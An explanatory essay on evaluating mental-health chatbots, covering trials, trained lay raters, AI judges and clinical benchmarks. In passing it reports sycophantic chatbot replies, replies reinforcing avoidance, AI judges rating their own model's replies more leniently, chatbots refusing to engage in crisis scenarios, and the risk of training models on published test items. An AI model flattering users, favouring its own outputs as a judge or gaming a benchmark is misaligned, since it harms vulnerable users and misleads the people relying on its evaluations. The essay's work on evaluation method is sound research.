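A text service can ask its users directly how they are feeling. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022), 756 visitors to a chat helpline filled in questionnaires about suicidal thoughts and related problems before and after the chat. On average, they reported an improvement in suicidal thoughts. But people tend to contact a helpline at a bad moment, so some might have felt better an hour later without the chat.

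### What chatbot trials have measured

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of its kind. It tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list.

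Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and there was still a difference at eight weeks. Therabot users rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

The Therabot trial provides evidence of therapeutic impact, which no panel of raters could have supplied. It does not show that Therabot's replies caused the improvement, because the people on the waiting list had no comparable activity. Regularly attending to their problems, or expecting to get better, could account for part of the participants' improvement. Participants also reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in over safety concerns or to correct inappropriate replies, so the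 trial tested a supervised chatbot.

Other randomised experiments have measured outcomes other than symptoms. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, for instance, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood but seemed to leave them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. People can't detect this difference by rating replies.

No published study seems to have linked raters' scores of a chatbot's replies to the same users' later symptoms. The studies of clinicians, lay raters and AI judges compared only their scores, and the Therabot trial compared users with non-users. So nobody knows whether a reply that psychiatrists score 5 helps users more than one they score 3, or whether lay raters' scores would be worse at predicting which replies help more.

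Scoring the conversations from a finished trial would be a cheap way to start, but the results would be hard to interpret. People who are recovering may write calmer, clearer messages, which are easier for a chatbot to answer well. High scores would then correlate with recovery even if the replies had no effect on it. Randomly assigning people to two chatbots that raters had already scored differently would give a firmer answer.

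### What can settle each kind of claim

Claims about a chatbot need different kinds of evidence, even when the same panel of raters appears to support them all.

| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts | The transcript |
| Its advice suits a man who has panic attacks | Accepted treatment for panic |
| The user felt understood | The user's own report |
| Users like this one often attempt suicide | Follow-up of many such users |
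| The chatbot reduces depression | A randomised trial that measures symptoms |

Appropriateness depends on professional standards, and a clinician who knows them can judge it from the text if the conversation includes enough information about the person. The value of that judgement depends on the evidence behind the standards. For example, a clinician may object when a chatbot tells a man with panic disorder to avoid the bus, because in trials people with the disorder improved by facing what they feared. The clinician is relying on other people's outcomes, without having measured this man's.

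Other standards have much less evidence to support them. When one psychiatrist marks a reply down for not mentioning that an AI wrote it and another doesn't mind, both are relying on professional opinion, and a larger panel would only show which opinion is more common. A trial could randomly assign users to a chatbot that does or doesn't remind them it is an AI, and record how many later seek help.

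Safety involves both kinds of judgement. A clinician can identify a reply that gives dangerous instructions or ignores a suicide plan, and a developer should fix it without waiting for someone to be hurt. But if clinicians find nothing wrong in a set of transcripts, that does not show that the chatbot is safe to use for months. Growing dependence on the chatbot or gradual withdrawal from friends might not be visible in any single reply, so researchers would have to follow users over time to detect them.

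## Can rater training or AI judges replace clinicians?

Clinicians' time limits how much a developer can evaluate. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations and required nearly 93,000 scores. Doctors checked a small sample of the exchanges, spending about 80 seconds on each and earning $65 for a session of about 16. At that rate, having a doctor check each of the 6,329 exchanges once would have taken 145 hours and cost about $26,000. Developers who can't afford this can train non-clinicians to do the scoring or use a language model.

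### Lay counsellors who learned to rate therapy

The best evidence that training works comes from Goa, India, where lay counsellors learned to treat depression and harmful drinking. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) compared the counsellors' ratings of one another's recorded sessions with experts' ratings of the same sessions. The project excluded anyone with a health qualification. Trainees attended a three-week workshop, took a 150-question exam and showed their skills in role plays.

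Nineteen of them then began treating patients and met weekly in small groups for up to 90 minutes. Each group listened to a whole session, averaging 43 minutes, and members scored it alone before discussing it. Over ten months, they had at most about 65 hours of this practice, on top of the workshop. Experts led the groups at first, and the counsellors later took turns leading. However, according to *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of lay counsellor-delivered psychological treatments*, local specialists still supervised the counsellors during the pilot stage.

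The scales ran from 0 ("not done") to 4 ("excellent"). They covered general skills, such as using open-ended questions, and skills specific to each treatment, such as helping a patient practise refusing a drink. The table shows how much higher the counsellors' average was than the experts'. These differences come from the published averages and don't always match the differences printed in the paper.

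| Skills rated | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General counselling | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Depression treatment | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Drinking treatment | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The counsellors rated sessions more generously than the experts throughout, as lay raters usually do. All three differences between the groups were statistically significant in the first stage, but none was in the third. Singla and colleagues concluded that lay therapists could learn to assess sessions as well as experts do.

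Similar averages don't establish that, because two raters can have the same average and disagree about every session. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the experts' and counsellors' scores. It equals (s₁² + s₂² − s₃²) / (2s₁s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores and s₃ is the standard deviation of the differences between them. For the drinking treatment, the correlation is roughly 0.7 in every stage. By the third stage, it falls to about 0.5 or lower for both general skills (from about 0.6) and the depression treatment (from about 0.75).

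Practice therefore seems to have made the counsellors less generous without making them better at telling good sessions from poor ones. The falling correlations may not mean that they got worse, since the sessions had also become more alike on those two scales. Only 12 of the 19 trainees went on to the second stage, and they were chosen for their counselling skill, so some of the change may reflect that selection.

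The experts were not a very reliable standard either. When Singla and colleagues averaged three raters' scores, agreement within each group (ICC) was about 0.6 for both counsellors and experts, which corresponds to roughly 0.35 for one rater.

In a later trial in Goa, the raters had less practice. They were 26 mothers who counselled other mothers with depression and met for supervision once a month. Singla, Ratjen and colleagues, in *Peer supervision for assuring the quality of non-specialist provider delivered psychological intervention*, found that the mothers' ratings still differed significantly from the experts' halfway through the trial. The experts then explained the scale again item by item, paused the recordings to discuss each part, and gave individual mothers feedback. By the end, the two groups' average ratings no longer differed significantly. But when mothers rated the same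 recording twice, one to four weeks apart, their two scores correlated at only about 0.5.

This trial also compared the mothers' ratings with patients' outcomes, which studies of chatbot replies have not done. Patients whose sessions scored higher were more active three months after giving birth, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.38. The ratings did not correlate significantly with depression at six months, but with about 44 patients, the trial would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

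Both projects relied on experts. The mothers were also supposed to meet on their own, but one said they didn't rate sessions without a supervisor there, and a supervisor worried that wrong advice went uncorrected. Newer projects in India have moved peer ratings to a phone app. *Evaluating the costs of developing a digital supervision tool* (Kamat, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app cost about $130,000 to develop. Clinical experts still supervise the health workers who use it.

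### Why this worked better than brief training

The Goa counsellors had far more practice than the trained crowdworkers in Kumar and colleagues' study, and each week they heard why an expert's score for a session differed from theirs. They were also learning to provide the kind of counselling they were rating. Someone who has tried to help a patient plan the week, and seen it go badly, may notice when another counsellor skips that step.

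Their task was also narrower, because each treatment had a manual that defined a good session, while a chatbot user could want almost anything. The test was easier to pass as well, since Singla and colleagues looked for similar averages and Kumar and colleagues measured agreement on individual conversations. The two sets of results therefore differ less than "trained to match experts" and "failed to match experts" suggest.

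The wording of the scale matters as well. *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence* (Kohrt, Ramaiya and colleagues, 2015) describes how ENACT was built, a scale that health workers in Nepal use to rate one another's counselling. It has 18 items with three levels each, and every level describes what the counsellor does. On recent life events, for example, a counsellor who doesn't ask about them gets a 1, one who asks but doesn't connect them with the person's current problems gets a 2, and one who makes the connection gets a 3.

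Raters had trouble with earlier versions. They lost track when they had to count open-ended questions. They also thought it unacceptable to give a colleague a 0, and used the lowest level more once it became a 1. The most worrying problem was that when a trainee forgot to ask about suicide, raters would mark the item "not applicable" instead of giving it the lowest score.

Kohrt and colleagues removed the "not applicable" option and wrote role plays in which every item applied. Someone evaluating a chatbot's real conversations can't make every item apply, because many of them give no reason to ask about suicide. The rater has to recognise when the question was needed, a judgement the Nepali raters found difficult.

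More than half of the gap between experts and non-specialists in ENACT's reliability figures comes from the number of raters. The experts' ICC of 0.88 is for the average of seven raters, while the non-specialists' 0.67 is for the average of three. An average of three experts would reach about 0.76. *ENhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic factors (ENACT) tool* (Spedding, Kohrt and colleagues, 2022) found similar reliability when two professions in South Africa rated the same recordings (0.66 for clinical psychologists and 0.69 for registered counsellors). Those counsellors were not lay people, though, and the South African version had dropped the item on suicide.

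People without a licence can learn to rate particular counselling skills about as consistently as experts do. After months of training, they resemble crisis-line volunteers more than the lay raters in most chatbot studies, and they are no longer especially cheap to employ. Nobody seems to have trained crowdworkers this thoroughly to rate chatbots.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is quicker to set up. A developer gives a language model a prompt containing a rubric and a conversation, and instructs it to return scores in a fixed format. For the reply that told a man with panic attacks to avoid the bus, the rubric might include a scale from 1 to 10 for how strongly the chatbot encourages avoidance, with a description of what each range means. The model would return a score, a reason and the problematic words from the reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues' judge works like this, with a rubric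 of about 5,000 words.

The developer then has people score some of the same material and compares their scores with the AI judge's. On VERA-MH's suicide-safety rubric and Kumar and colleagues' empathy questions, AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But agreement on one rubric doesn't establish agreement on another, and the result depends heavily on how the comparison is done.

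### Good rankings and inflated scores

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compares how people and AI judges score replies on seven qualities. Three people with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 messages. Each message had ten replies, nine from language models and one from a human. Four AI judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), all now out of date, scored the same replies. The analysis left out any scores a judge gave its own replies.

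The ICCs in the table show whether judges and experts ranked the sources of the replies similarly. They don't reflect any constant difference in strictness, which the next column shows. The last column shows the gap between the experts' scores for the best and worst models.

| Quality | ICC across the four judges | Judges' average minus experts' | Best model minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 1.44 |
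| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 1.44 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.98 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 1.52 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.81 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.50 |

The AI judges ranked models well on guidance and informativeness. They also ranked them well on empathy, although their empathy scores were over half a point too high on a five-point scale and the estimates were less certain. Safety had the lowest intraclass correlation coefficients. The paper suggests that judging safety and relevance may require specialist knowledge that the AI judges lack.

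That may be right, but the ICCs could also be low because the models scored so similarly. The last column shows that the three qualities with the lowest ICCs are also the three on which the models differed least. For safety, the experts gave every model between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little difference to rank. The low ICCs therefore don't show whether the judges can recognise unsafe replies.

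The high ICCs also overstate how closely the AI judges agree with experts on individual replies. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICCs, so mistakes about single replies largely cancelled out. On guidance, o4-mini had the highest ICC in the table, 0.95, yet its scores for single replies were typically about one point away from the experts'. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to compare two models over many conversations, but using it to decide which replies to block would be much riskier.

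The human scores may also be rough. Each expert spent five to ten minutes per conversation reading ten replies and giving 70 scores, which is between four and nine seconds per score, including the reading.

*Mind Companion* also found that its AI judge ranked the sources as mental-health professionals did but scored them higher. On ten pairs of replies, the judge gave GPT-5.2 an overall average of 6.65 out of 7 and the human therapist 4.47, while the professionals gave them 5.30 and 3.52. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would not recover the professionals' scores, because GPT-5.2's lead was 2.18 points in the judge's scores and 1.78 in the professionals'.

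The paper also reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between the judge and the professionals and calls the judge a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. With only ten pairs and one source rated far higher, a judge could get a high correlation just by recognising which replies came from the model, even if it couldn't tell GPT-5.2's better replies from its worse ones.

### Harm that judges overlook

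Inflated scores from AI judges matter most when they hide a fault. On *Mind Companion*'s scale for counterproductive or inappropriate content, where 7 means there is none, the AI judge gave all ten of GPT-5.2's replies a 7, while the professionals' average was 5.10. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, the experts took off an average of 0.28 points per reply for safety, while o4-mini took off 0.03. Most of the AI judges in CounselBench missed every sentence that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or incorrect.

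These judges used broad criteria, such as avoiding harmful suggestions. With VERA-MH's long list of specific questions, GPT-4o was too strict almost as often as it was too lenient. A judge may find more faults when the rubric names them, but it could then miss faults the rubric leaves out. No one seems to have tested this by having one judge score the same replies with both kinds of rubric.

Some benchmarks leave out the most dangerous conversations. In MindEval, a benchmark from the health company Sword Health, one language model plays a patient, the chatbot under test plays the therapist, and a third model scores the transcript. *Inside MindEval* (Pombal) explains that an early version included a scale for handling crises. The chatbots either behaved safely throughout or refused to engage, so the scale didn't separate them, and the company dropped it along with all scenarios of imminent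 self-harm. A MindEval score therefore doesn't measure how a chatbot would respond to someone with a suicide plan.

### Matching psychologists who disagree

Sword Health develops its own language models for mental health, so it stands to benefit if others accept its test. It has released the code, prompts and human ratings. Four psychologists rated the same 60 simulated conversations as the AI judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to check its ratings. Three chatbots had each talked with 20 simulated patients. The psychologists scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical competence and ethical conduct.

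Pombal reports agreement as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Between psychologists, tau ranged from about 0.12 to 0.37. Ignoring ties, two psychologists agreed on which of two conversations was better 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AI judge's tau with the psychologists' average was about 0.38, which corresponds to 69% agreement.

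Pombal correctly concludes that the judge's agreement with psychologists is within the range of their agreement with one another, but that range is low. When asked which of two chatbots had done better with a particular patient, the judge agreed with the average psychologist about 67% of the time. The company chose Claude as the judge over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because its scores were distributed most like the psychologists', which may make the agreement look slightly better than it would with new raters.

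Comparisons across many patients are more stable. MindEval runs each chatbot with 50 patients, and when the company switched to a different judge, more than 85% of the pairwise rankings between chatbots stayed the same. But adding patients can't resolve disagreements over standards like the one among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, and such disagreements also affect an AI judge through the people who write its rubric and check its scores.

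One of the psychologists objected that the AI reinforced avoidance by keeping patients in their comfort zone, which was also the problem with the bus reply. The overall agreement figures don't show whether the judge lowered its scores for this.

### Judges that agree with one another

Pombal found that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini agreed more with one another than with the psychologists. Weilnhammer and colleagues found something similar: Claude Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's scores for the same conversations had a correlation of 0.91, and rewording the rubric made almost no difference. The correlation between doctors' ratings and those of a closely related judge was 0.49, although the doctors rated single exchanges rather than whole conversations.

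AI judges could agree so closely because they are less erratic than people, who get tired and read carelessly. They could also agree because they make the same mistakes, since companies train their models on similar text and in similar ways. We can't tell from their agreement alone which explanation is right.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the judge on replies that the chatbot Grok 4 had written to deserve a 1 or a 10 on each risk. The judge separated the two kinds almost perfectly. This check is less independent than it sounds, because Grok wrote the replies from the same definitions that the judge used. Extreme examples are also easy to tell apart, and real chatbots' faults are usually less obvious.

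AI judges can also favour their own replies. In MindEval, GPT-5 ranked its own performance as a therapist higher than other judges did. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judges were not generally more lenient towards models from the same company, but did rate replies from their own model as less concerning. A judge that applies the same standard for a good reply as the chatbot will tend to overlook mistakes that result from that standard.

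This complicates the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest chatbot in their audit. It averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, and another Claude model had scored the conversations. When the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism as the explanation for Claude's lead, but they compared the 1.9 with GPT-5's score from the original audit, in which Claude models had played the users and judged the conversations. The agreement between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 across all 810 conversations is better evidence that the lead is real.

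Pombal recommends combining the scores of AI judges from several companies. That should reduce favouritism, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

### What 27 doctors can validate

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their audit, SIM-VAIL, clinically validated. It combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The simulated user tries to draw out a harmful reply over up to ten turns, and the judge scores 13 kinds of risk. The main finding is that concerning behaviour tends to increase as a conversation goes on.

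For the validation, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of how safe or harmful a chatbot's reply was. The researchers checked the doctors' medical licences, but 17 didn't state a specialty. Of the other ten, six were general practitioners or family physicians, three were non-specialist doctors and one was an anaesthetist. None of the 27 is known to have been a psychiatrist, though some of those who didn't state a specialty may have been.

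The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores correlated at 0.41. If the doctors' errors were independent, one doctor's scores would correlate with the doctors' shared view at √0.41, or about 0.64, and the judge's at 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. On that assumption, the judge followed the shared view more closely than a typical doctor did.

That makes the judge a reasonable stand-in for doctors like these on an overall question about safety. General practitioners treat many people with depression and can surely recognise a reply that encourages self-harm. They may be less likely to notice the subtler harms that SIM-VAIL is supposed to detect, such as reassurance that feeds an obsession or agreement that strengthens a delusion. The doctors didn't separately rate the 12 more specific kinds of risk and quality.

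They also saw only one user message and the chatbot's reply to it, so the validation didn't test whether the judge can detect danger that builds up over a conversation. For example, "That sounds like a wonderful plan" is harmless in most conversations, but not after a user has spent nine messages describing three nights without sleep and a decision to sell the house.

Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings, and the researcher who ran that part of the study works there. Microsoft makes a competing chatbot, Copilot, which was not among the nine tested.

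One psychiatrist checked the AI judge's ratings of whole conversations by scoring a third of them, and agreed well with the judge (an ICC of 0.73). The same psychiatrist had helped write the user profiles, choose the risks and design the scoring. The agreement therefore shows that the judge can apply this psychiatrist's view of what is dangerous, but another psychiatrist might have a different view.

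## What would a clinically informed evaluation require?

A clinically informed evaluation must give clinicians a definite claim to test, enough of each conversation to judge it, and criteria that cover the faults they would look for in practice. Hiring clinicians to score replies isn't enough by itself. Four projects published in August and September 2026 gave clinicians quite different jobs, and none of the projects followed real users.

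### Define the claim, then choose the raters

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. Clinicians who compared the new model with the old one found a reduction of 39–52%. Both figures can be right, because a company's policy and a clinician's opinion are different standards. Anyone who cites either figure should say which standard it is based on.

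A testable claim specifies the product, its users and the behaviour. For example, the developer of an app for panic attacks might claim that, in conversations of up to 20 messages with adults who have begun to avoid buses or shops, the app encourages avoidance less than 2% of the time. Clinicians can write scenarios to test that claim, and the results could show that it is false. A claim such as "safe for people with anxiety" covers so many users and faults that a good result on almost any test would seem to support it.

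The claim also has to specify which version of the system it covers. Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues, in *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, describe Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that originally followed fixed rules. Tessa gave users diet content after an upgrade to generative AI that its researchers allegedly didn't know about. No test of the fixed replies could have covered the generated ones.

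In Cantor and colleagues' tests, the consumer versions of models answered fewer dangerous questions about suicide than the versions outside developers use. But Transluce found that the consumer versions were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. The two studies measured different things, since Cantor and colleagues asked single questions and Transluce simulated long conversations with people in crisis. A developer can't assume either result applies to its own product.

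Once the claim is clear, choosing who should judge it is easier. *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* points out that a crisis assistant needs different knowledge from a tool that answers questions about psychiatric drugs. The people rating them need different knowledge too. Diet advice looks harmless to most readers, so a test of Tessa would need clinicians who treat eating disorders. A test of suicide safety needs people with crisis training, and many licensed counsellors have had little.

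### Have clinicians write the test

With MentalHealthBench, OpenAI tries to go beyond emergencies, the focus of most earlier tests, and beyond broad criteria fixed in advance. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, and that clinical experts in 22 countries helped develop it. According to its disclaimer, an AI model wrote the item, so the figures need checking against OpenAI's paper before being quoted. If they are right, each conversation has about four criteria on average, which suggests that the experts tailored the criteria to each conversation instead of applying one long checklist.

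Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) saved work by building *HealthBench-Psych* from the mental-health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 did the first screening, and three licensed clinicians (a doctor, a social worker and a counsellor) voted on which conversations to keep, leaving 610. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had objected in *Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) that most of the people who scored HealthBench's mental-health cases were clinicians from other fields. Selecting the conversations more carefully doesn't solve that problem, because the three clinicians did not write new criteria and AI judges still mark each reply against criteria from HealthBench's physicians.

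The largest topic among the conversations selected from HealthBench was mental health around pregnancy and birth, with 112, while only 19 were about suicide or self-harm. A good HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a crisis.

The scoring formula can also hide clinically important differences between replies. In HealthBench, a reply's score is the points for the criteria it meets, divided by all the positive points available. Suppose that asking directly about suicide is worth 10 points, giving a crisis line 6 and acknowledging the person's feelings 4. A reply that acknowledges the person's feelings and gives a crisis line but never asks about suicide scores 10 out of 20, or 0.5, the same as a reply that only asks about suicide. An average over hundreds of conversations can't show which of these replies a model tends to write. Setting the weights is a clinical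 decision, and clinicians may want some failures to rule out a reply regardless of its other points.

Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, to define and validate 14 behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are less clear-cut, such as helping with a story about suicide when details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. A developer can treat failures on the first seven as faults to fix, while failures on the others need more research or discussion first.

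Vowels and colleagues' K-Bench covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Its 200 scenarios draw on accounts from people with lived experience and vary 122 features, including past trauma, sources of support and how openly the person talks. Clinicians' ratings set the standard for its AI judge.

| Project | What clinicians did | What was automated | Money and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
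| MentalHealthBench | Helped develop the conversations and criteria | Synthetic conversations | OpenAI's own project, testing the kind of product it sells |
| Transluce's evaluation | Helped define and validate 14 behaviours | Users and scoring | Special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under published terms |
| HealthBench-Psych | Chose the conversations | First screening and scoring | No external funding |
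| K-Bench | Rated 151 conversations | Users and scoring | Two authors listed at Kivira Health, one of them now at OpenAI |

Transluce published a template of its agreements with the three companies and a disclosure of the conditions under which it worked. Readers can start with these documents to judge its independence, including who paid for what.

Writing good criteria usually takes several attempts. Parks, Travers and colleagues note in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* that raters' standards change as they see more conversations, and recommend that experts revise the criteria while reviewing real user data. The final check of agreement then needs conversations that nobody used for the revisions, because the rubric may fit the old examples well but fail on new ones.

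### Use whole conversations

HealthBench-Psych gives a model an existing conversation and collects one reply. This can show whether the model asks a sensible question, but not whether it uses the answer. K-Bench's conversations run for up to 20 turns, so a user can mention drinking early and suicidal thoughts much later, and the chatbot has time to ask about both.

Testing chatbots in long conversations requires someone to play the user. A language model usually plays users in crisis, since researchers can't expose suicidal people to chatbots that may be dangerous. Simulation also allows a fair comparison, because researchers can test every chatbot with the same simulated users. If Transluce spread its 50,000 conversations evenly, each of its 157 simulated users talked to each of the 77 model variants about four times. Repeats matter because a chatbot may respond well to a disclosure once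 and badly the next time.

The simulated users have to be realistic, and this is hard to check. Vowels and colleagues compared theirs with real people in 50 voice conversations with a system called Amanda. They converted short pieces of text into numerical representations of their content and found substantial overlap between the two groups. But the original studies had excluded anyone who showed signs of risk, so the comparison covered only simulated users who weren't at risk and provides no evidence that the suicidal ones were realistic. It also can't show whether a simulated user would react to a bad reply as a person would, for example by changing the subject or leaving.

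Transluce had better information to work from, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Few outside researchers have anything comparable. Transluce has released a dataset that describes this use, which could help other teams write more realistic simulated users.

### Blind the raters and say who they are

Raters shouldn't know which chatbot wrote a reply, whether that chatbot is the new version, or how other raters judged the reply. Removing names may not be enough, because some models have a recognisable style. Asking raters afterwards to guess which chatbot wrote each reply would show how well the blinding worked. Blinding can't remove a rater's interest in the result. For example, HealthBench-Psych's clinicians made their choices without knowing how the AI had classified each conversation, but they were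 members of the research team.

A report on an evaluation should give each rater's profession, licence, relevant experience and employer. According to USC Viterbi, more than 70% of CounselBench's raters were licensed, so nearly 30% may not have been. This matters if a company wants to say that licensed clinicians approved its chatbot.

An evaluation should report reliability in the same detail, because a single pooled figure can hide variation. K-Bench's clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time across its seven scored dimensions, but only 75.3% of the time on the severity of the risk. Flathers and colleagues reported a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79 for the first round of their selection and 0.49 for the second, when one clinician was much more lenient than the other two. AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but falls less when nearly all items belong in one category.

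Scores by dimension can also reveal a weakness that the overall score hides. Overall scores for the 125 configurations K-Bench tested run from 81 to 99 out of 100, so even the worst looks respectable. Scores on exploring risk, which includes asking for the information needed to understand the danger, run from 22 to 93. A buyer who saw only the overall score could choose a chatbot that responds kindly to people in danger but gathers almost no information about that danger.

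### Keep disagreements visible

Vowels and colleagues combined the clinicians' answers about each K-Bench conversation into one record. They took the most common answer and had the principal investigator and a research associate review ties and discrepancies. Some step like this is hard to avoid, because an AI judge needs a definite answer to match. But a model that matches the combined record perfectly may still be reproducing one side of a disagreement among the clinicians.

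Flathers and colleagues also decided by majority, but released each clinician's vote. Dwyer and colleagues propose keeping the spread of experts' scores along with the average, as the SIRI-2 suicide-response test does. In one SIRI-2 item, a client says that their thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. One helper replies that they are a trained professional and can be told, and the other reflects the client's fear that people would be shocked. The experts' scores averaged −2.14 for the first reply and +2.14 for the second, but the experts disagreed much more about how bad the first was (standard deviation 1.07) than about how good the second was (0.38).

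When a panel judges safety, a minority verdict may be the most important one. If one of three clinicians thinks a reply could get someone killed, a majority vote records it as safe. The developer should at least ask that clinician why, since no one else is likely to know which line prompted the concern. The clinician may have misread the reply, or the other two may have missed something.

### Publish the test or protect it?

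Publishing more about a test makes it easier for others to find its mistakes, but also easier to train a chatbot to pass it. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's prompts, scoring examples and transcripts private to make such training harder. Transluce published more than 50,000 transcripts, its rubrics and over a million judgements, so anyone can look for replies that its AI judges scored wrongly.

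Both positions are reasonable, but keeping the test secret requires more trust from the public, particularly when the test's developers have links to companies in the field. They could partly solve this by publishing some of the scenarios and letting independent clinicians inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Scores on the two parts should be similar. If a new model does much better on the published part, its developer has probably trained it on those scenarios.

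### Let lay raters screen, then check what they passed

Clinicians can't read every reply, so a developer may want lay raters to screen replies and send only the suspicious ones to clinicians. The example below uses the 60% sensitivity and 86% specificity that lay majorities achieved in detecting endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study. These rates are illustrative, and other raters or replies could produce very different ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies contain endorsement.

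| | Contains endorsement | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters flag it | 180 | 98 | 278 |
| Lay raters pass it | 120 | 602 | 722 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The clinicians receive 278 replies, confirm 180 and dismiss 98 as false alarms. The other 120 true cases of endorsement never reach them. If the developer treats the clinicians' total as complete, it will report endorsement in 18% of replies when the true rate is 30%. Better clinicians wouldn't fix this, because the cases are missed before the clinicians' review.

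If the clinicians also read a random sample of 100 of the 722 passed replies, they should find endorsement in about 17, which would suggest that lay raters missed about 120 cases across all 722. Chance could move that estimate to between roughly 70 and 170, but even 70 would be far too many to ignore. Clinicians should read the sample mixed with the flagged replies, without labels, so that they don't expect one group to be bad and the other good.

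The saving in doctors' time is still large. The doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study took about 80 seconds per exchange. At that speed, reading 378 replies would take 8.4 hours, compared with 22 for all 1,000. Lay rating also takes time, since the borrowed rates are for the majority verdict of several people on each reply.

HealthBench-Psych used the same kind of check on its AI screen. The screen had rejected 4,359 conversations as unrelated to mental health. The researchers hid 150 of these among the 641 it had accepted, and the clinicians judged nine of the 150, or 6%, to be relevant. At that rate, the screen would have missed about 260 relevant conversations. It had correctly found 587, so its sensitivity was around 69%.

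The researchers' rule was to search again if more than 5% of the sampled rejects were relevant. Another search recovered 14 more conversations. The clinicians then found one relevant conversation among 25 newly sampled rejects, or 4%, so the search ended. But a sample of 25 is too small to show that the rate had fallen. If it had still been 6%, a sample of that size would have contained at most one relevant conversation about 55% of the time. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some conversations.

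Small samples are even less useful for finding rare dangers. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 replies are seriously dangerous and lay raters detect them at the same rates. The raters would miss four, and a random sample of 100 passed replies would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Clinicians should therefore read every conversation in which a user mentions suicide, abuse or signs of psychosis, whatever the lay raters thought of the replies. Random samples are better for finding common faults such as endorsement.

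### People with lived experience as judges

Parks and colleagues argue that people who use mental-health care should help write the criteria and rate the conversations, including those that developers use to calibrate AI judges. One patient told them that chatbots had been very helpful, but only because the patient knew a lot about therapy and could ask for the right things in the right language. The patient would never trust the same chatbots with the average person.

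One argument against relying on clinicians or developers to play the users is that they know what a breathing exercise is for and recognise a therapeutic question. Someone who has never had therapy may misunderstand both, so a chatbot that does well with informed users could fail with everyone else.

People with lived experience can also judge things that a clinician has to guess. They may know how it feels to receive a crisis number as the first response to a painful disclosure, and whether they would have closed the chat. There is some evidence that this perspective adds information. Support-seekers' reports of how a reply made them feel were only weakly related to communication experts' scores, and clients' views of their relationship with a therapist are associated with treatment outcomes.

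Their judgement has limits too. Having had depression doesn't qualify someone to judge a reply to a person with mania, and people who have recovered enough to join a panel may remember a crisis differently from how they experienced it. They may also like a chatbot that agrees with them. A panel therefore needs people with experience of the problem in question, including some for whom treatment didn't work.

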